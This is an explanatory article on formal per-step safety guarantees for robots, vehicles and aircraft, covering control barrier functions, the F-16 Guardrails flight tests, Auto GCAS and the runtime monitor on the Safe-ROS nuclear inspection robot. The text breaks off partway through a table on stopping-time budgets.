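# Formal per-step safety guarantees for robots and vehicles whose failures cannot be undone

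## Why some failures call for a guarantee at every step

A per-step safety guarantee is an assurance that a machine stays within a stated safety limit every time its software acts. Engineers use such guarantees for aircraft, robots and automated vehicles, which can kill or injure people within a fraction of a second. An accident rate, the more familiar safety measure, instead describes how a machine or fleet behaved on average over many hours.

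A computer controls a robot through a series of short control steps. In each step, it reads the sensors, estimates the robot's position and speed, picks a command and sends it to the motors or brakes. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran a learned control policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into commands) at 50 steps a second on a humanoid robot, and another at 100 steps a second on a small drone. At these rates, a poor command usually does little harm because the next one can quickly correct it.

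An irreversible failure is an event, such as a death, a crushed hand or a destroyed vehicle, that no later action can repair. Robotics researchers also use "irreversible" more loosely. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of test tasks for learning robots, includes an object that falls off the table, a motor that burns out under too much load, and a box that the robot tapes shut before filling it. These failures are final only for the robot, since a person can pick up the object or replace the motor. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines irreversible failure mathematically. Once a system leaves its allowed states, it enters an end state and stays there whatever it does next. The probability that the system has stayed safe can therefore never rise as time passes.

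### Too close to the wall to brake

A safety rule that only forbids a car from touching anything is too weak, because a crash can become unavoidable before contact. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, shows this with a vehicle that drives straight at a wall. If its speed is v and its strongest braking is u, it needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop. A car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. If it is only 24 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 14 km/h even if it brakes as hard as it can.

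The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit, which for the car means every position short of the wall, at any speed. The recoverable set contains only the states from which some available control keeps the car inside the constraint set for good. At 20 metres a second, a car 26 metres from the wall is in both sets, but a car 24 metres away is only in the constraint set. Roboticists call states in the constraint set but outside the recoverable set inevitable collision states.

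The share of collision-free states from which a crash can no longer be avoided grows with speed. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) sampled 12,000 states of a steered vehicle near an obstacle and tried 22 emergency manoeuvres from each. From 2.60% of the collision-free states, none of the manoeuvres avoided a crash. The share was 0.34% at speeds below one metre a second and 4.37% above four. These figures depend on a learned model of the vehicle and on the chosen manoeuvres, and other manoeuvres might avoid a crash from a few of these states.

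A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. No controller can make the constraint set forward invariant, since a car that starts 24 metres from the wall at 20 metres a second will leave the set whatever the controller does. The recoverable set can be made forward invariant because, from every state in it, at least one command leads to another state in the set. A controller that always picks such a command only has to look one step ahead, but a single wrong command can take the system out of the set. At 20 metres a second, the car covers 20 centimetres in a step of a hundredth of a second. If it is 25.1 metres from the wall, it can still stop by braking now, but if it coasts for one step, it will be 24.9 metres away and unable to stop in time. Control barrier functions turn the requirement to stay in the recoverable set into a limit on each command.

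### Fallbacks and safe states

Derajić reports that the standard numerical method for finding the whole recoverable set handles at most five or six state variables and takes seconds to minutes even on small problems. A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves would have to repeat the calculation after every new observation.

Many designs therefore use a smaller set of states that can be checked quickly. Each has a fallback, a simple and trusted behaviour that takes over when the main controller cannot be trusted, and a safe state that the fallback steers towards. The usual choice is braking to a standstill. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such designs, defines the recoverable states of a given fallback as those from which it can bring the system to the safe state within a fixed time without breaking a limit. The fallback must then be able to hold the system there indefinitely.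 As long as the main controller keeps the system within the recoverable states, the fallback can bring it to safety.

The fallback may have to work with less information than the main controller. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) covers robots whose estimate of their own state becomes unreliable. A monitor detects the problem, and control switches to a fallback that uses only the measurements that are still reliable. For a drone, the safe state is at rest on the ground. The method also restricts normal flight so that the drone always stays where the fallback could land it safely.

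*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) argues that a robot can run an aggressive, learned or experimental controller without any proof about that controller, as long as the robot remains recoverable, and applies the idea to a full-scale autonomous racecar. The fallback controller needs the proof instead, and it has to work from the worst state in which the main controller can leave the robot.

### Never, rarely, or little on average

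The strictest of the three promises developers can make about harm is that it never happens as long as a stated model of the machine and its surroundings holds. They can keep this promise by making a recoverable set of states forward invariant, so that the machine never leaves it. To cover wind, friction or the movements of other people, the designer sets bounds on them and plans for the worst case inside the bounds. Derajić notes that worst-case planning in dense crowds is a known cause of the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner finds no permissible way forward. Jang and colleagues object more fundamentally that a strict division of states into safe and unsafe is unrealistic when sensor noise and disturbances are random. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, however rarely, no controller can guarantee that harm will never happen.

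A probability limit allows harm with at most a given probability, per step or per mission. Mestres and colleagues require the robot to stay within its allowed states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar formula for planning and states that the limit is valid only if the state estimate, the predicted motion and the description of the uncertainty are valid.

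Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses the third promise, which is that the expected total of unwanted events will stay below a threshold. The designer decides how much each event counts toward the total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out one standard version, in which the total is the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits counting for less.

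A budget on the expected total harm permits single disasters because it averages over runs. Suppose a scrape counts as 1, a fatal crash counts as 1,000, and the budget is 0.1 per run. A robot that scrapes something in one run out of ten meets the budget exactly, and so does a robot that kills someone in one run out of 10,000 and otherwise does no harm. Discounting later events can make this worse. With a discount of 0.99 per step and 100 steps a second, a crash ten seconds into the run counts for only about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one.

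Some budgets amount to one of the stricter promises. If the only cost is 1 for a failure and the failure ends the run, the expected total is the probability of failure, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes for falls of legged robots. A budget of zero allows no violations, and *FISAR* (2020) uses this to rewrite a limit on every step as a limit on a total. Mestres and colleagues show that a suitably small budget for unsafe steps implies a probability limit for the whole episode, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a robot that fails in one run out of 1,000 and then spends 100 steps in an unsafe state averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run. It satisfies a 1% probability limit but exceeds the matching budget of 0.01.

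Budgets remain in use partly because learning algorithms handle them better. When Mestres and colleagues trained directly on the probability limit, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, with each run counting only as safe or unsafe. They switched to the stricter budget, and the resulting walking policy broke its limits on height, tilt and balance far less often than one from ordinary training. However, their experiments did not meet some of the theory's conditions, including the number of trial runs per update, so the formal guarantee does not apply to that policy.

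### How small risks add up

A limit on the probability of failure is meaningful only with a stated time span. A robot that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour. If each step carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of irreversible failure, the chance of failure within the hour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^360,000, or about 30%.

The same calculation can start from a target failure rate and give the probability of failure allowed at each step. Suppose the target is one failure in ten million hours, the kind of figure that safety standards set for machines. Spread evenly over 360,000 steps an hour, this allows a probability of about 2.8 in 10 trillion per step. Testing can hardly confirm such a low number. A thousand robots running day and night would take more than a year to reach ten million hours, and at the target rate they would have only one failure on average in that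 time.

Real steps are not independent. A robot that is on ice now will probably still be on ice a hundredth of a second from now. Even so, the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the chances at the separate steps, however the steps are related. Mestres and colleagues rely on this rule. For the robot above, it means the chance of a failure during the hour is at most 36%. A designer can therefore divide the risk allowed for a mission by the number of steps to get a limit for each step. A 1% allowance for a ten-second run at 50 steps a second comes to one in 50,000 per step.

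The true hourly risk may be far below the ceiling. If the dangerous steps all fall in the same few hours, most hours are free of risk, and in the extreme case the chance of a failure in a randomly chosen hour is no more than one in a million. But this clustering also means that the average understates the risk during a dangerous stretch. If one step in a thousand is on ice, and each step on ice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure while all other steps are safe, the average risk per step is still one in a million, but the chance of failure during ten seconds on ice is 63%.

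In a small example from Jang and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid and fails if it enters a forbidden square. It goes where it intends with probability 0.6 and otherwise drifts or stays put. Its chance of survival depends at first on the starting square, but after a while it falls by the same fraction at each step for every starting square. The controller and the environment together determine that fraction. Over unlimited time, the chance of survival is typically zero unless the controller can reduce the probability of failure to zero.

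In theory, a guarantee that a failure will never happen keeps the total risk at zero over any number of steps, because the risk at each step is zero. The remaining risk is that the model behind the guarantee is wrong, and that risk grows with use.

### Five assumptions behind a guarantee

Every per-step guarantee depends on the motion model, the state estimate, the actuators, the fallback, and the stated safety property. The example of the car and the wall shows how each can affect the guarantee.

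On a wet road that halves its braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25. A guarantee computed for dry asphalt would let it drive on until it was too late to stop. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* points out that machines working near their limits are the hardest to model, so such guarantees are "weakest where they are needed most". The model also has to cover how others move. One of Derajić's planners assumed that pedestrians keep a constant velocity, and it collided with some who did not.

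The controller has only an estimate of the car's state and of the obstacles around it. If the car is travelling at 21 metres a second when its sensors report 20, it needs 27.6 metres to stop. Derajić assumes that new obstacles appear only at the edge of the sensors' range, but this fails if a person steps out from behind a parked van.

Actuators, the brakes and motors that carry out commands, have to deliver the force assumed in the model, and on time. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds four metres to the stopping distance. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists delayed feedback, lost sensor data, wrong predictions of human movement and a mismatched model among the ways active safety systems fail. *Physical AI* describes hardware protections, such as torque limits and protective stops, that bound the damage when a bad command gets through.

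A fallback can fail because no acceptable command exists. Derajić describes several obstacles that a vehicle could avoid individually but not together, because the manoeuvres conflict. For example, a car could swerve left around a cyclist or keep right of an oncoming truck, but not both. A fallback can also fail because the state it treats as safe is dangerous in the machine's surroundings. Standing still protects a robot among fixed obstacles, but other traffic can hit a car that has stopped on a motorway.

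A guarantee covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) observes that roboticists have traditionally defined physical safety as staying out of a set of unsafe states, a definition precise enough to support decades of proofs, but that safety can also depend on the wider situation as it unfolds. For example, a proof that a kitchen robot never touches a person does not rule out the robot leaving a pan of boiling water within a child's reach.

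## Control barrier functions: keeping an F-16 inside its flight limits

A control barrier function expresses a machine's remaining safety margin as a single number and limits how fast that number may fall. A computer can check the limit at every control step, whether the commands come from a person or a program. In September 2024, engineers tried the method on an F-16 whose pilot had instructions to break its flight limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the flights and their safety filter, Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. To their knowledge, nobody had used such a filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

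Barrier functions were first used to check finished designs by proving that a system could never reach a bad state. Control engineers later used them to choose commands while a system runs, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount in their tutorial on safety filters, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). An early application was adaptive cruise control for cars, in a 2014 conference paper cited in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024).

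### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Suppose an aircraft must not sink below a certain altitude, its floor. Let d be its height above the floor, w its sink rate and a the greatest upward acceleration it can reach. It needs a height of w²/(2a) to stop sinking, by the same formula that gives the stopping distance of a car. Its safety margin is the height that would be left over:

h = d − w²/(2a)

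At w = 100 metres a second and a = 20 metres per second squared, recovery takes 250 metres, and the pilot feels about 3 g, or three times normal weight. An aircraft 450 metres above the floor has a margin of 200 metres. At 250 metres the margin is zero, and only an immediate pull-up at full strength will stop the descent at the floor. For an aircraft that is level or climbing, the margin is d. The constraint set contains the states in which d is not negative, and the recoverable set contains those in which h is not negative.

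The barrier condition limits the rate at which h changes:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, measured per second. At the edge of the recoverable set, where h = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the margin cannot fall any further. Inside the set the margin may fall, but no faster than α times its current value. In the worst case it follows the curve h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting margin and t is the time, which approaches zero without reaching it. With α = 0.5, the margin can lose at most about 39% of its current value in a second. A system that starts in the set and always obeys the condition therefore stays there, which makes the set forward invariant. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state in the set, the actuators can deliver at least one command that satisfies the condition.

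The condition becomes useful once it contains the command. An upward acceleration u reduces the sink rate, and the margin then changes at the rate w(u/a − 1). Putting this into the condition gives

u ≥ a(1 − αh/w)

For the aircraft sinking at 100 metres a second, with α = 0.5, a margin of 200 metres requires no upward acceleration, so the pilot may hold the sink rate steady. A margin of 100 metres requires 10 metres per second squared, and a margin of zero requires the full 20. With a larger α, the filter acts later and requires a more abrupt pull-up. In a steady descent it starts to act when the margin falls to w/α, which is 200 metres for α = 0.5 and 50 metres for α = 2.

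### The nearest safe command

A filter has to choose one command among all those that satisfy the condition. The usual choice is the one closest to what the pilot or main controller wanted. Engineers write the machine's motion as f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f describes how the state changes without any command and g describes the effect of the command u. At each step the filter solves this problem:

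minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the inequality is the rate of change of h, since ∇h lists the slope of h in each state variable. The quantity to minimise is a squared distance and the condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Actuator limits add further linear conditions.

In the example with the floor, the filter outputs the larger of the pilot's command and the minimum acceleration the condition requires. At a margin of 100 metres, that minimum is 10 metres per second squared, so the filter passes on a command of 15 unchanged and raises a command of 5 to 10. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the general case of one condition and no actuator limits. The formula calculates how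 far the wanted command falls short of the condition and adds the smallest correction that closes the gap.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the filter again, because the main controller needs no proof.

### Why a suitable function is hard to find

Many functions that look sensible fail as control barrier functions because actuators have limits. For example, a rule might limit the sink rate in metres a second to half the height in metres. An aircraft 200 metres up and sinking at 100 metres a second is exactly at the limit. But the permitted sink rate is now falling by 50 metres a second every second, and the aircraft can slow its descent by only 20 metres a second every second. It cannot stay within the limit, so the rule does not yield a control barrier function. Singletary and colleagues note that systematic methods exist for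 finding suitable sets when the controls are unlimited, but that the task becomes "quite difficult" when the controls have limits.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, finds the whole recoverable set. For every state, it computes how close the system will come to breaking a limit under the best possible control from then on. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) describes this value as the best achievable minimum of a chosen safety measure along the path. States with a value of at least zero are recoverable. A stricter version computes the value for the worst possible wind or other disturbance at every moment.

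For the aircraft above its floor, the best control is a full pull-up, and the lowest height it reaches is d − w²/(2a). The function h from the example is therefore the Hamilton-Jacobi value, found by hand. Most machines have no such formula, so a computer must compute the value on a grid covering every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the two variables in the example give 10,000 points. The eight variables of the aircraft model in Guardrails would give 10^16.

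### Simulating a turn instead

Guardrails avoids the grid by examining only the aircraft's current state. At each step, a computer simulates a fallback manoeuvre that starts immediately and runs for a fixed time. It records the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path. It also checks whether the path ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The smaller of the two results is the new margin, h_I. If h_I is at least zero, the fallback can keep the aircraft safe, provided that the model is right. Hobbs and colleagues call a set found in this way implicit, because the simulation defines its edge without a formula.

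The F-16's fallback was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Staying level keeps the aircraft between its altitude floor and ceiling, and turning around takes it away from a geofence, the boundary of an airspace it must not enter. A steeper bank makes the turn tighter but presses the pilot harder into the seat. At 200 metres a second, a level turn at a 60-degree bank has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and subjects the pilot to 2 g. At 75 degrees, the radius shrinks to 1.1 kilometres and the load rises to 3.9 g.

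Like other fallback-based designs, this one treats fewer states as safe than the aircraft could recover from. If the aircraft's fallback pulled up at 10 metres per second squared instead of 20, it would need 500 metres instead of 250 to stop the descent. The filter would then intervene against a pilot 400 metres above the floor who could still recover with a harder pull.

A quadratic program based on h_I would need its slope in every state variable. The computer would have to track how small changes in each of the eight variables spread through the simulated path, and Singletary and colleagues found that this scales poorly. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's command instead:

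u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

The constant β sets how close to the edge of the set the aircraft must be before the fallback gains influence. Far inside the set, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge, λ is 1 and the fallback has complete control, which keeps h_I from becoming negative. In between, the two commands are blended, so if the pilot commands 0.5 g, the fallback commands 3 g, and λ is 0.4, the aircraft receives 1.5 g. Unlike the quadratic program, the blend does not compute the nearest safe command, so it can change a command that was already safe.

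### The flights of September 2024

The X-62 VISTA is an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing flight software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, it made five flights with Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in collaboration with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot was at the controls throughout. The flights covered 14 test points, or planned trials, and Singletary and colleagues report that all of them succeeded.

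For the altitude tests, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres). The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The blending factor λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit. While the pilot pushed against the floor, fluctuations in λ made the aircraft bounce gently up and down. A stronger blending function or a more aggressive fallback could reduce the bouncing, but the engineers chose to leave the pilot more authority near the limit.

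In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, and the pilot then gave hard roll commands towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds. With λ close to 1, the filter reduced these to small commands and the aircraft held its course.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew toward the geofence in a 75-degree bank, turned away, and came back nose-down in a steep bank the other way, reaching the geofence and the altitude floor at the same time. The filter turned the aircraft away from the fence and let the pilot pull up, but limited the commanded load to 4 g. In the longest test, at ten minutes, the pilot tried several times to exceed the position, altitude and load limits. The aircraft did not cross the geofence or the floor.

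Only the g-load went outside its permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g, by fractions of a g, although the command stayed within the range. The filter enforced this limit by cutting off the command at the permitted values, without a barrier. That would suffice if the aircraft followed commands with a simple lag, as the model assumes, but the real response was more complicated and overshot. The statement by Singletary and colleagues that the filter satisfied the limits in all tests is therefore true only if one ignores these small excesses. They suggest adding a safety margin to the command, or using a better actuator model with a proper limit on the load itself.

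The model behind the guarantee is much simpler than an F-16. It treats the aircraft as a point whose nose always points in its direction of travel, does not predict changes in airspeed, and neglects wind. During a turn at 200 metres a second with a 60-degree bank, a wind of 30 metres a second towards the geofence would carry the aircraft more than 500 metres further than the model predicts. Singletary and colleagues defend the simplification by citing drones and walking robots on which barrier filters worked with even cruder models, and theory that gives practical assurances for the full system. They report no test that deliberately varied wind or another disturbance.

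They also found the filter too cautious near the floor because it started to act relatively far from the limit. They report rapid losses of speed in some tests, which limits on pitch and angle of attack might prevent. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company he co-founded to turn this research into products, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Fourteen successes are weak evidence of how often the filter would fail. If the tests were independent and equally hard, a filter that fails 19% of them would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 14. The tests mainly check whether the model behind the proof is good enough. A mistake during them would have done no harm, because the floor was an imaginary surface thousands of metres above the ground.

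According to the article's overview, Guardrails also supervises AI pilots. The VISTA can fly under AI control, but it did not do so in the reported flights. The proof covers any source of commands that meets mild mathematical conditions, but the flights do not show whether, for example, a program that reacts faster than a person would make the bouncing at the floor worse.

### Ground collision avoidance: switching at the last moment

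The US Air Force has had a filter with a simulated fallback in service since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an intact aircraft into the ground, which they may do when they faint in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such crashes among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

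The Auto GCAS fallback maneuver rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The computer predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the computer takes full control and flies the recovery until the aircraft is clear. Engineers call such a switch between a main controller and a trusted one the Simplex architecture. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

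Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because pilots had to trust the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the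 ground.

The same criterion also applies to a barrier filter. In the floor example, a steady descent uses up the margin h in h/w seconds, and the filter starts to act when 1/α seconds are left. With α = 0.5, it starts two seconds ahead, which is too early by the standard of the 1995 study. An α of at least 0.67 would meet that standard. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) identifies premature activation as a drawback of automatic recoveries and proposes a ground-avoidance system that uses barrier functions to reduce it.

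To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also switch it off. It protects the aircraft for most of a flight but does not guarantee safety at every step.

Its record is nevertheless far longer than that of Guardrails. In development tests it performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighter units. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its count is older. Both count only saves, and estimating a failure rate would also require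 the number of collisions that the system should have prevented but did not.

### Filters that get stuck

A barrier filter can keep a machine safe and still stop it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot is driving north to a charging station and a round pillar is exactly in its way. As the robot approaches the pillar, the filter reduces its forward speed. The original command contains no sideways motion, and the filter adds none because it picks the safe command nearest to the original. Eventually, that command is to stand still. Researchers call the point where the robot stops an undesired equilibrium, and the situation a deadlock.

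A small disturbance does not always push the robot off the line and free it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that some of the points where it gets stuck attract the system, so it drifts back. This can happen even in a linear system with a single unsafe region of simple, convex shape. Chen and colleagues list two further faults, in which the filtered system circles forever or moves away without bound.

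Reis and colleagues add conditions to the quadratic program that steer the system away from unwanted equilibria at the edge of the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, change the program so that no unwanted equilibria remain inside the set, and also remove one type on its edge. Chen and colleagues tune the main controller together with the filter, including the constant α, and choose the settings that bring simulated runs closest to the goal. This removed attracting deadlocks in their obstacle-avoidance examples, but they tested it only in simulation and only on linear systems.

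When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, no repair can remove every deadlock. The best possible outcome is a single unwanted equilibrium that does not attract the system, so almost any disturbance frees it. A deadlock is mostly a nuisance for a warehouse robot, which can stand still until someone helps, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying.

### Late commands and wrong models

The proof that h stays non-negative assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. Real filters correct it at intervals, and the machine takes time to respond. If the aircraft is sinking at 100 metres a second with a margin of zero, and the full pull-up begins half a second late, it will pass the floor at about 45 metres a second.

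A fallback-based filter also checks its simulated path only at separate moments, so the path could break a limit between checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider this check good enough for most practical purposes. Where it is not, they suggest checking more points or tightening the limits by a calculated amount. They also suggest a buffer that makes the filter act earlier, to guard against a late switch to the fallback.

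The standard way to handle forces that the model leaves out, such as wind, is to bound the disturbance and plan for the worst case. If gusts can push the aircraft down at up to 5 metres per second squared, a pull-up of 20 slows the descent by only 15, and the filter reserves 333 metres instead of 250. This is cautious because it assumes the gust never ends. A method by So and colleagues instead limits the total effort of the disturbance over time. If gusts can add at most 10 metres per second to the sink rate in total, the worst case is that they add it all at the start, and the aircraft needs about 303 metres. This budget also covers a gust of 10 metres per second squared that lasts one second, which would exceed the bound of 5. The guarantee still fails if a disturbance exceeds the budget.

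Their method, LEAP-CBF, computes for each state how much disturbance effort it would take to cause a failure while a fixed fallback is in control. The filter intervenes when this amount falls to the chosen budget. In simulation, So and colleagues had six robots swap places while responding to commands with a lag that was absent from training. LEAP-CBF kept the best balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goals as the lag increased. A rival filter that planned for the worst case at every moment did about as well at moderate lags but much worse at long ones. They also tested the filters on a four-legged robot as a small drone turned unexpectedly towards it, and LEAP-CBF again did best.

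However, the filter relies on a value learned by a neural network, and the proofs hold only for the exact value. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to the learned version, as So and colleagues state. Filters that have to build their barrier from camera images, as on many robot arms, add perception errors to the model's errors.

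## Runtime verification: a separate monitor on a nuclear inspection robot

A barrier filter depends on a model of how the machine moves. A runtime monitor can work with less, because it only checks a stream of measurements against a formally stated property. Engineers can often keep a monitor small enough to verify, even when the controller is too complicated. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Britain plans to decommission 17 old nuclear sites, where radiation, contamination and unstable structures can make inspections dangerous for people.

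### A safety system with one rule

The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its main controller consists of standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a toolkit for robot software. These packages estimate the robot's position on a map, plan a path to the next inspection point and send speed commands to the wheels. Nobody has verified them, and sensor noise or a wrong position estimate occasionally leads to an unsafe movement.

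The safety system enforces one rule, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. One program reads the laser scans and records "too close" if the smallest distance is below 5 cm. An agent program, written in the Gwendolen language, then carries out its only plan, which is to send a stop signal and record "stopped". An interceptor program between the main controller and the wheels normally passes on speed commands unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

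Benjumea and colleagues want the safety system to have its own sensors and computer eventually. In the prototype, it shares one LiDAR and one computer with the main controller. If the LiDAR misses a glass door, neither system will react to it.

### From a rule to a verdict

In runtime verification, an engineer first writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step", and F means "now or at some later step". Benjumea and colleagues entered their rule in structured English into FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into formulas. The result was

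G(too close → F stopped)

In words, whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it has stopped or will stop at some later step.

Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that each have a condition, such as "too close and not stopped". At each step while the robot runs, the monitor receives an event listing the facts true at that moment and follows the matching arrow to the next state. Each state has a verdict. It is "violated" if no possible future could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if no possible future could break it, and "undecided" otherwise. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a standard method for finding these verdicts. It builds one automaton for the rule and another for its opposite, and determines which of the two can still succeed after the events so far.

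The verdicts depend on how the engineer phrases the rule. In this example, a robot comes too close to an obstacle at step 2 and stops at step 5:

| Step | Too close | Stopped | "Never move while too close" | "Stop within two steps" | "Stop eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | yes | no | violated | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | yes | no | violated | undecided | undecided |
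| 4 | yes | no | violated | violated | undecided |
| 5 | yes | yes | violated | violated | undecided |

A monitor can catch a broken "never" rule in finite time because one bad moment breaks it for good, but it can't catch a broken "eventually" rule, because a robot that has ignored an obstacle for an hour might still stop in the next second. The monitor can't confirm that the robot obeys "stop eventually" either, since even after stopping, the robot could come too close again and not stop. A monitor built from the Safe-ROS formula would therefore never report anything. Adding a deadline fixes this by turning the requirement into a "never" rule. "Stop within two steps" means that the robot must never spend two further steps moving after it comes too close.

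The monitor can return the verdict "satisfied" for a one-time goal. For example, the rule "reach the charging station at some point" is satisfied as soon as the robot arrives.

### What the proofs cover

Benjumea and colleagues instead used their formula before deployment, to check the Gwendolen agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program. The model checker confirmed that whenever the agent has recorded "too close", it eventually records "stopped".

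This is much weaker than the original rule. The agent itself records "stopped" right after sending the stop signal, without measuring the speed of the wheels, so a robot with broken brakes would also satisfy the property. The rule requires an immediate stop, but the proof sets no time limit because the model checker cannot handle explicit timing. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking real-time behaviour separately in future work.

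The simulated environment used for the proof may also have a gap. The code printed in the paper sends the agent random "stopped" reports but no "too close" reports. Unless other code supplies these, the agent is never too close during the check, and the property holds trivially.

In a second proof, Benjumea and colleagues modelled the interceptor's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the model outputs zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. However, the robot runs a separate Python program. In the Dafny model, a stop request stays active until a message cancels it, but Benjumea and colleagues describe the real interceptor as resuming when no new stop signals arrive, so the proof does not cover how the real robot starts moving again.

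### Stopping on cue, but not always safely

The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its start, first in a simulated nuclear waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In simulation, it came too close to walls and objects so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the path planner. The safety system still had to intervene several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

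Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the robot's speed, its distance from the obstacle after stopping, or how often it completed the mission. They present the work as a proof of concept and plan experiments with deliberately injected faults.

They also write that stopping "does not automatically guarantee a safe state", particularly near a hazard. Radiation may damage the electronics of a robot that stops beside a strong source, and a robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route. They want a future version to guide the robot back to a door along stored waypoints. A full safety argument would have to define the safe states for each site and explain how the robot recovers from a stop.

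### Detection, enforcement and the time budget

Detection produces only a verdict, such as an alarm to an operator, while enforcement changes what the machine does. In Safe-ROS, the interceptor enforces the verdicts, and it could fail even if every verdict were correct. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only "never" rules.

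A monitor for the rule "never hit an obstacle" detects a violation only at impact, so engineers instead monitor whether the machine is still in its recoverable set, with enough time left to act.

The time needed has four parts. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre a second, scans its surroundings ten times a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With plausible delays, the worst case is:

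| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor period: wait for the next scan | 0.10 s | 10 cm |
| Detection delay: process the scan and send the stop signal | 0.05 s | 5 cm |
| Actuation delay: motors begin to brake | 0.05 s | 5 cm |
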